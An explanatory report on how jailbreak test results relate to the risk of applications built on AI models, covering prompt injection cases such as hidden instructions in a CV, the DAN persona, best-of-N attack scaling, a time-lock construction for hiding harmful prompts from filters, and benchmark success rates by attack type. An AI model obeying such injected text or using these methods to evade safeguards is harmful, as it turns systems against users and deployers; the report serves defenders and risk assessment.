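# What a model's resistance to jailbreaks says about the risk of applications built on it

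## Models, applications and the risk each carries

A few companies train large AI models, and many more organisations build products on them, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools for searching a firm's own documents. The companies that train the models also teach them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that a user crafts to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Testers measure how often jailbreaks work, and an organisation choosing a model often takes a good result as a sign that the product it builds will be safe.

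Suppose a company has trained its model not to swear. The model politely refuses when a user asks for a string of curses, but supplies them when the same user asks it to play a foul-mouthed pirate in a school play. The user has changed only the framing of the request. A famous early example of such framing was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a block of text that gave ChatGPT a rule-breaking persona to play. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, users could add DAN to almost any question and get an answer that the model would otherwise have refused.

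### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain mistakes

In a prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model will read. These turn the model against its user or its deployer, the organisation that builds or runs the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has typed nothing unusual and may never notice. A database can keep commands separate from stored data, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this vulnerability.

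People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" loosely. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained of repeatedly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking, and he faulted the US standards agency NIST for classing jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST's later taxonomy (2025) treats a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, and an indirect prompt injection as an attack by a third party, often against the main user.

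Some failures involve no attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes the case of an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer about its bereavement policy. A Canadian court made the airline pay $812.02. The customer had asked an ordinary question, and no jailbreak test would have caught the mistake.

Another of CoSAI's cases is harder to classify. A customer talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. This looks like a jailbreak, since the customer crafted the input and the chatbot did what its owner would have forbidden. NIST's definition would probably cover it if the dealer had given the chatbot instructions about prices, because the definition includes restrictions set by the deployer as well as those set by the company that trained the model. But that company had no reason to teach its model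 to refuse cheap car sales, so a model with a perfect jailbreak score could have made the same deal.

### From model to endpoint to application

The model is the trained AI system before anyone adds filters or builds a product on it. Customers of a commercial provider (the company that trains or serves the model) rarely use it in that state. They use an endpoint, which is the model plus any safeguards running on the provider's service. Safeguards are everything a provider uses to stop harmful output. Anthropic's July 2026 account of how it protects one of its Claude models lists safety training, access controls, offline monitoring and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

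Two endpoints built on the same trained model can differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general release with conservative safeguards, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. On certain topics, Fable 5 users got replies from Claude Opus 4.8, a different and less capable model. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

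An application is a product built on a model, usually through an endpoint. It has its own data, tools, permissions, users and system prompt (standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user writes). NIST notes that a weakness in one model can affect many applications, and that each application can add its own risks, such as exposing its private data.

CoSAI divides responsibility on the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its scheme has more roles than the three layers here, but the roles map onto the layers roughly as follows.

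| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it | Main duties in CoSAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system, including its refusal training | Provider | Test the model; publish its known weaknesses and version changes |
| Endpoint | The model plus classifiers, account checks and monitoring | Provider, or a cloud company that serves the model | Enforce access policies; validate inputs; monitor outputs |
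| Application | System prompt, data, tools, permissions, users | Deployer | Control what the model can reach; filter inputs and outputs; handle incidents |

CoSAI gives the example of a customer chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection, and divides responsibility among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the injection and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for isolating customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application's developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data, and the organisation running the application is responsible for classifying that data and deciding what the chatbot could see. Testing the model could have revealed only its susceptibility to the injection. CoSAI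 expects the parties to blame one another if responsibility isn't divided in this way.

The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers places jailbreak filters in the platform layer and the inspection of plugins and data connectors in the application layer. A customer that buys a finished product such as Copilot takes on the least work. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no provider's endpoint, so it must supply any classifiers it wants.

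### What a jailbreak test measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged to have produced harmful output. If they make 200 attempts and 30 succeed, the ASR is 15 per cent.

The attack success rate (ASR) is simple to calculate, but it depends on choices that the number does not show, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testers choose a set of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and how many tries count as one attempt. They choose a human or automated judge to decide which replies count as harmful. They also choose how to configure the target, and the system prompt alone can change the result. An ASR of 10 per cent for one model and 20 per cent for another supports preferring the first only if these choices match closely enough.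 A test can also be exact but worthless if its criterion is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

A raw ASR also combines how often a model misbehaves on plain requests with how much worse it gets under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with the Resilience Gap, which is the safe-response rate on plain requests minus the rate under attack. A model that answers safely 95 per cent of the time on plain requests and 80 per cent under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points. A model that drops from 70 to 65 per cent has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe in both conditions, so comparing models' safety requires the baseline rate as well as the gap.

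Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, though sources define them differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of the target questions in a specific domain. They tested with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five that each earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. They reported separately on attacks that drew answers to all eight. CNAS uses the term for a text that works across many requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses it for a jailbreak that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards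 and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak could therefore mean that no attack drew answers to six of eight questions, or only that none drew answers to all eight.

An attacker's persistence also matters. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies, as a patient human attacker would. NIST describes one that begins with harmless-looking messages and works towards the forbidden request over several turns. Maple and colleagues leave adaptive attacks out of their benchmark, in which each test is a single message from a fixed collection, followed by a single reply. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it means the benchmark doesn't cover attackers who try something else after a refusal.

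### From a success rate to a risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For harm from a jailbreak, the probability has parts of its own. Somebody has to try, the attempt has to get past the safeguards, and the output has to turn into damage:

probability of harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(harm, given a success)

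Attack success rate (ASR) is only a rough estimate of how likely a jailbreak attempt is to succeed, because real users choose different attacks from testers. How many people will try depends on who the users are and what they want. Whether a success does damage depends largely on what the application can read and do.

Two applications with the same jailbreak score can carry very different risks, as an example with invented figures shows. Both applications use the same endpoint and have an ASR of 5 per cent. One is a public shop's chatbot that can issue refunds by itself. One conversation in 1,000 includes an attempt, and half of the successful attempts cost the shop money, so harm occurs about once in 40,000 conversations. The other application summarises documents for a company's own staff. One conversation in 100,000 includes an attempt, and one success in 100 does any damage, so harm occurs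 about once in 200 million conversations. Harm is therefore 5,000 times more likely per conversation at the shop, even though the ASR is the same, and this doesn't take into account the size of the losses. The shop could also cut its risk sharply by having an employee approve each refund, without changing the model. For applications that call tools, David C suggests judging the impact of a prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The same test suits a jailbreak by a user.

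The consequences also fall on different people. In one kind of harm, a user extracts dangerous help, such as working malware, and third parties suffer. The application hardly matters here, because the attacker can use whichever product is easiest to jailbreak. In the other kind, a user turns the application against its deployer by obtaining refunds, extracting private data or producing something embarrassing under the company's name. NIST's list of attackers' aims includes both the first kind (enabling misuse) and the second (invading privacy or manipulating the tools a model controls).

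Provider tests mostly address harm to third parties. Cunningham and colleagues set eight questions, all about weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique covers, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily an attacker can find it. It does not measure what a deployer loses. Anthropic also says it does not intend to prevent Claude from revealing system prompts, and it publishes its own. The same disclosure may be a loss for a deployer, because a carefully written prompt can be a commercial secret, as NIST observes.

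Independent benchmarks also focus on harm to others rather than to the deployer, though the two overlap somewhat. Maple and colleagues test eleven categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and privacy. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its deployer as well as hurting its targets. But the benchmark excludes tool use and system-prompt extraction, so it does not test whether an application will give improper refunds or leak its instructions. It is reasonable to leave those tests to the deployer, since a provider cannot test for breaches of a refund policy it has never seen, and NIST acknowledges that developers often do not know how others will use their systems. Problems arise when a deployer assumes that the provider's result covers both kinds of harm.

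The deployer has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It does not prescribe a level, because the right one depends on the application and the law that governs it. A bank assistant that can move money needs a much stricter limit than a museum guide chatbot that can be talked into rudeness. Neither application can probably be made free of risk, as Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. NIST describes designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool.

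An organisation that relies on someone else's model therefore needs answers to three questions:

- What does a good test result guarantee about attacks that the testers did not try? NIST cautions that evaluations describe one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.
- How does the risk of an application change when someone discovers a new attack? A published jailbreak can raise the number of attempts as well as their success rate.
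- Do fixes arrive in time? The exposure window runs from the moment attackers can use a jailbreak until the fix is active in a given application, and expected losses grow with its length. Some deployers call a pinned version, a dated release that stays available until the provider retires it. If the provider's fix consists of a newly trained model, the window for those deployers stays open until they switch.

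## Mathematical arguments about what testing can guarantee

An attacker whose jailbreak fails can usually try again, so a deployer who knows that 1 per cent of attempts succeeded in testing does not yet know how likely a persistent attacker is to get through. Simple probability theory connects the two numbers and also limits what anyone can conclude from a test in which every attack failed.

### Repeated attempts

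Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (n), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. When the attempts have different chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this version for the risk that at least one of many queries to a deployed model will produce a harmful reply.

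Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. Real attempts often share something, usually the request. Some requests get past a model's safeguards easily and others almost never do, so after a run of failures on one request, further tries will probably fail too. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives the general formula. If S is the chance that the model answers a given request safely on one attempt, and S varies between requests, the chance that k attempts all fail is the average of S^k over the requests. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 minus that average.

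Three hypothetical endpoints, each with an attack success rate of 1 per cent on a single try, show how much this matters. The figures give the chance that an attacker with a randomly chosen request succeeds at least once.

| How vulnerability is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
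| Half of requests work 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once would measure the same 1 per cent on all three, and could tell them apart only by trying the same request repeatedly.

The simple formula can overestimate an attacker's average chance of success when difficulty is uneven, and underestimate it when the attacker learns. If an attacker starts with a 1 per cent chance and gains a tenth of a percentage point with each try by studying the refusals, the chance of success within 100 tries is about 99.8 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the chance stayed at 1 per cent on every try.

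### What a clean test shows

When testers report that no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be above zero, and the same formula gives an upper limit for it. If the true rate is p, then n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no successes, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

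If 3,000 trials produce no successful jailbreak, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That rate may still be too high for a deployer. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a service that receives a million attempts can expect 1,000 successes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a success. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

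The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and the judge is reliable. If a tester reaches 3,000 trials by trying 100 requests 30 times each, and the request alone decides the outcome, the test counts as only 100 trials and the bound is 3 per cent. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, compared two automated judges with a blind human audit of 500 replies from a small open model under attack. The audit found that about 3 per cent of the replies both judges had passed were harmful (uncertainty range 1 to 9 per cent). A test that relied on those judges could therefore report no failures when the true rate was about 3 per cent.

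Even with perfect judges, the bound applies only to attackers who pick their attacks the way the tester did. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 attacks at random from a library of published techniques, and all of them fail. The result supports a success rate below 0.1 per cent for that library. It can't be used to estimate the success rate of a technique invented next month, which might be 80 per cent. If a tenth of all attempts then used the new technique, the overall success rate would be at least 8 per cent, eighty times the bound, even though the bound was correct for the library.

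Attackers also stop sampling at random once they find a prompt that works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that prompts which had succeeded once succeeded again about 20 per cent of the time. This is low for a "working" jailbreak but far higher than the success rate of random variations, and it is the relevant rate for anyone who copies the prompt.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

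Testing every request a million times is impractical, so several groups have looked for formulas that predict the result of a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues studied an attack that repeatedly sends the same harmful request with small random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until a reply counts as harmful. They used 159 requests from a public benchmark. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the attack succeeded on 41 per cent of requests within 100 tries and on 78 per cent within 10,000.

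If every request had been equally easy, a 41 per cent success rate after 100 tries would have meant about 0.5 per cent per try, and more than 99 per cent of requests would have succeeded within 1,000 tries. The slower rise suggests that the requests differed a great deal in difficulty. The random changes to the requests also mattered. When Hughes and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, the success rate barely rose.

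They fitted the rise with a power law, in which N is the number of tries per request and a and b are constants for each model:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cut −log(ASR) roughly in half. To test the law, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the attack success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high attack success rates, so a defender relying on them would underestimate the risk.

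Jones and colleagues studied individual queries rather than whole benchmarks. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If one query in 10,000 produces the behaviour half the time and the rest never do, a test of 100 queries has only a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous one, but a deployment with 100,000 queries is almost certain to produce a harmful reply.

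Their method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test:

score of the worst query in n ≈ c + d × log n

They then extend the line to much larger n. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour was too low 72 per cent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must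 have been very inaccurate. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt.

Two successors in 2026 made the differences between requests part of the formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

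ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. They tested three kinds of attack on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler estimate, which measured each request's success rate and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, missed by 12.04 points.

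The rule of three explains much of that difference. When 100 tries at a request all fail, the simple estimate puts the success rate at zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, 100 tries will all fail more often than not, but at least one of 1,000 tries will almost always succeed. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

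Biroli argues that no fixed power law holds. In his experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. He replaced the Beta curve with one with fewer extremely resistant requests, fitted it to 100 variations per request and predicted the result at 10,000. On two models, his predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by about 23 per cent of the true value. Feng and colleagues' formula was off by about 66 per cent on one model and 95 per cent on the other.

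Biroli also challenges Halder and colleagues' finding that a strong attack can make the share of unbroken requests shrink exponentially instead of by a power law. He argues that a limited set of test requests can produce the same pattern by itself, because once only the hardest request is left, the chance that it stays unbroken falls exponentially. His data fit that explanation, but he tested no frontier models. Most of his experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer of a commercial endpoint cannot do.

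On all of these curves, an attack with a low success rate on one try can have a high success rate over 1,000 tries. This matters more to a deployer than the choice of curve, and a hundred tries per request are often enough to reveal it. None of the formulas applies if the attacker changes method. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and Biroli excludes attacks that learn from earlier replies.

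### Proofs that some attack always exists

Several researchers have tried to prove that no amount of testing and repair could make a model safe against every prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Safety training can make the ill-behaved component's weight, α, tiny but, they assume, not zero. They also assume that the two components produce text different enough to identify which one it came from. The number β measures how much evidence each sentence gives, on average, about which component produced it.

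A prompt in the style of the ill-behaved component then works like evidence in a trial. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that component by about e^β, so even very long odds shift after a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved component's level, and that the length it needs is

length in sentences = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

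The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer, which gives defenders little added protection. With β at 5, making the component 160,000 times rarer lengthens the required prompt by only about 2.4 sentences. A protective system prompt helps in proportion to its length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, since attacks on better-aligned models must be longer.

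They also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy they had trained to behave badly as the bad component. About three sentences were enough to make the model more disagreeable, close to the predicted length. Disagreeableness is very different from giving weapon instructions, and nobody knows how well real models divide into good and bad components. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, or if a separate classifier blocks the prompt before the model reads it.

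*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there exist models for which no separate filter that runs much faster than the model can detect harmful prompts while letting ordinary ones through. The proof covers filters that can query the model during their own training but cannot see inside it. The paper considers faster filters because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter.

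The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time and that extra computers cannot speed up. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. Language models choose words partly at random. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with such a model, using the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look like random digits, in place of the random choices.
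3. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. The filter has no time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

A related theorem covers filters that check outputs. When harm is hard to recognise, some harmful outputs get past even a filter with more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A deployer can still check, for instance, whether a chatbot has issued a refund above $50.

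These theorems prove only that some models are hard to filter, not that all are. The model in the main proof contains a routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. The theorems also require that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. A provider can give its classifier that access, but a deployer that adds its own filter to someone else's endpoint usually cannot.

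### Whether the cryptography still holds

Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Their construction specifically assumes that nobody can shortcut a long series of squarings modulo an RSA number, the product of two large secret primes, without knowing the primes.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms in their statement and will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the RSA assumption is affected. Earlier that year, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on a signature scheme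 called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, neither of which is a time-lock puzzle.

The theorem might still hold without RSA. Cryptographers have recently built time-lock puzzles on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, and Ball and colleagues consider extending their proof to other puzzles. The December findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, some of which rely on closely related problems, so this approach is probably still available. One of their weaker results needs no cryptographic assumption. It shows that if the model and the attacker share a random secret key, the attacker can hide one harmful prompt from any filter. If every assumption failed, the theorem would no longer prove that filtering can fail, but defenders would still have no proof that it works.

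### What NIST said

In 2026 the trade site CybersecAsia reported that "NIST argues robustness is mathematically impossible". NIST's own June announcement is similar but more specific. It concerns a paper by one NIST scientist, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. In the announcement, he says that no "finite set" of guardrails can hold "universally" against prompts written to defeat it. Adding a guardrail to close a gap produces another finite set, so the argument still applies.

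The headline omits the words "finite set" and "universally". Vassilev argues against the idea that an organisation can secure a system once and then leave it alone. His definition of an aligned system also requires it to process acceptable prompts, so a system that refuses everything is not a counterexample. A museum guide that offers visitors ten fixed questions and no text box is not a counterexample either, but it shows one way a deployer can avoid the problem. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover faster when an attack succeeds.

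### Existence and cost

The usual reply to these theorems is that an attack can exist but be impractical to find. Encryption protects a file even though an attacker could in principle try every key, because the search would take too long. NIST similarly notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to build an exploit, and says defenders should aim to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

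The reply works best against Vassilev's theorem, which doesn't indicate how long a search would take. It is weaker against Wolf and colleagues, who show how to build the prompt and predict that it will be short, provided that the attacker has a good imitation of the bad component. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attack takes little computation by design, but real models may not resemble the one in the proof.

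A defender can use the repeated-attempts formula to estimate an attacker's costs. If each independent attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker pays c/p on average for the first success. At 10 cents an attempt, a success rate of 1 per cent means $10, and a rate of one in a million means $100,000. Safeguards can raise this cost by lowering p, as refusal training and classifiers do, or by raising c, as account bans do. Measured costs vary widely and can be very low. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o on half of their requests with 100 tries per request, at a cost of $9.

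The effort needed for a successful attack also changes as attackers get better tools. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured how attack success varied with the computing power used, and found that rewriting prompts was more efficient than methods built on numerical optimisation. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairings of attacking and target models. More capable models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A fixed application may therefore become easier to attack each time attackers gain access to a stronger model.

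The attacker's budget is also hard to judge from inside one organisation. A universal jailbreak that costs $100,000 to find costs $10 per use if attackers use it 10,000 times, and people who copy it from a public post pay almost nothing. Vassilev observes that when hackers find such a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. Many applications run on the same endpoint, so a deployer with little worth stealing can still face an attack developed for a richer target.

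## Tests of the model by itself

Most published figures on jailbreak resistance come from tests in which attackers send messages directly to a model or a provider's endpoint, not through an application. Some testers run a fixed set of attacks and count how many work. Others measure how much money, time or computing power a successful attack takes. Results sometimes conflict, even for the same model, and a deployer needs to know why before relying on any of them.

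### A benchmark of known attacks

In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of eleven categories, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. They prepared twelve attacks but scored only eleven, because the automated judge had trouble with the other. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent on plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, an average Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

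The small models account for nearly all of that rise. The three smallest had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the other five must have been close to zero. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when the testers asked directly.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps, but their data cannot distinguish between them. A model may fail to understand a request disguised in code and reply harmlessly. The judge may fail to decode a harmful reply and pass it as safe. Or the model may recognise the disguise as typical of jailbreaks and refuse. Only the last is real resistance, and a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests in the same format.

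Averaging can also produce a negative gap. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 11 per cent of plain requests, and one of the eleven attacks works 90 per cent of the time while the other ten never work. The average unsafe rate under attack is about 8 per cent, so the gap is about minus 3 points, even though anyone who knows the one effective attack can break the model nine times in ten. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, the report on version 0.5 of the benchmark, noted that weak attacks dilute strong ones because the score gives every attack equal weight.

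The attacks in version 1.0 differed considerably in how often they drew unsafe replies. Role-play and templates did so 35.7 per cent of the time on average, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8 per cent of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each did so between 12 and 15 per cent of the time.

The effect of the attacks also depended on the type of harm. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies 1.56 per cent of the time, compared with 16.67 per cent under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent. Sexual content had the highest rate on plain requests, and its rate fell slightly under attack. The rates under attack for all eleven categories were between about 15 and 23 per cent. A deployer who tested only plain requests would therefore underestimate the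 risk most for some of the gravest harms.

Even the 11.08 per cent figure for plain requests does not estimate how models treat harmful requests in general. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, and preferred those that most of the other models had handled safely, so that jailbreaks would have some refusals to overcome.

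The benchmark leaves out conversations, tools and the effect of a deployer's own system prompt. Maple and colleagues also excluded closed commercial models, partly because providers' terms may forbid this kind of testing. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about an endpoint with strong classifiers.

Most of the benchmark's grades are relative to a reference model. A model earns "Very Good", the second-highest grade, if it gives unsafe replies no more than half as often as the reference model. If the reference model did so for 20 per cent of attacks, a model that did so for 10 per cent would earn that grade. Goel and colleagues warned that their version's grades were not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

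### Errors in automated judging

People cannot read every reply in a large benchmark, so MLCommons uses a group of language models as the judge. Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 replies. It labelled 16.4 per cent of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe replies as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, accepting more false alarms as a result.

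If u is the true share of unsafe replies, a judge with these error rates should flag

flagged share = 0.836 × u + 0.379 × (1 − u)

The first term is the unsafe replies that the judge catches, and the second is the safe replies that it wrongly flags. Even if every reply were safe (u = 0), the judge would flag 37.9 per cent of them. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack and 11.08 per cent on plain requests. Both figures are far below the 37.9 per cent minimum, so the measured error rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark.

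Maple and colleagues clearly define the 37.9 per cent as the share of safe replies that the judge flagged. If it were instead the share of flagged replies that were safe, the contradiction would disappear. A likelier explanation is that the 859 replies, which came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, were harder to judge than the benchmark's. Plain refusals are easy to classify, so the judge would do worse on a sample with few of them than on a benchmark full of them. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the reply than with the person labelling it, which fits this explanation.

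The human labels are also imperfect. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but only one person labelled the rest.

If the judge missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies in the benchmark and only its false-alarm rate was lower than in the check, the true figures depend heavily on how much lower that rate was.

| Safe replies wrongly flagged | True unsafe share, plain requests | True unsafe share, under attack | True gap |
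|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 points |

The true unsafe rate under attack could be nearly twice as high in one case as in another, and the published figures don't show which case is right. The gap between the unsafe rates for plain requests and for attacks varies less, but only because the table assumes the same false-alarm rate for both. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that replies to jailbreak prompts are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe replies to plain requests and 13 per cent of safe replies under attack, the true gap would be zero.

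Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise. They argue that the grades are still usable for comparing models, because the same judge scores every model and much of its error cancels. The error cancels only to the extent that the judge makes similar mistakes on each model's replies, and they concede that it may not. A deployer can use the benchmark as rough evidence that one model is weaker than another, but shouldn't use its percentages to calculate expected losses.

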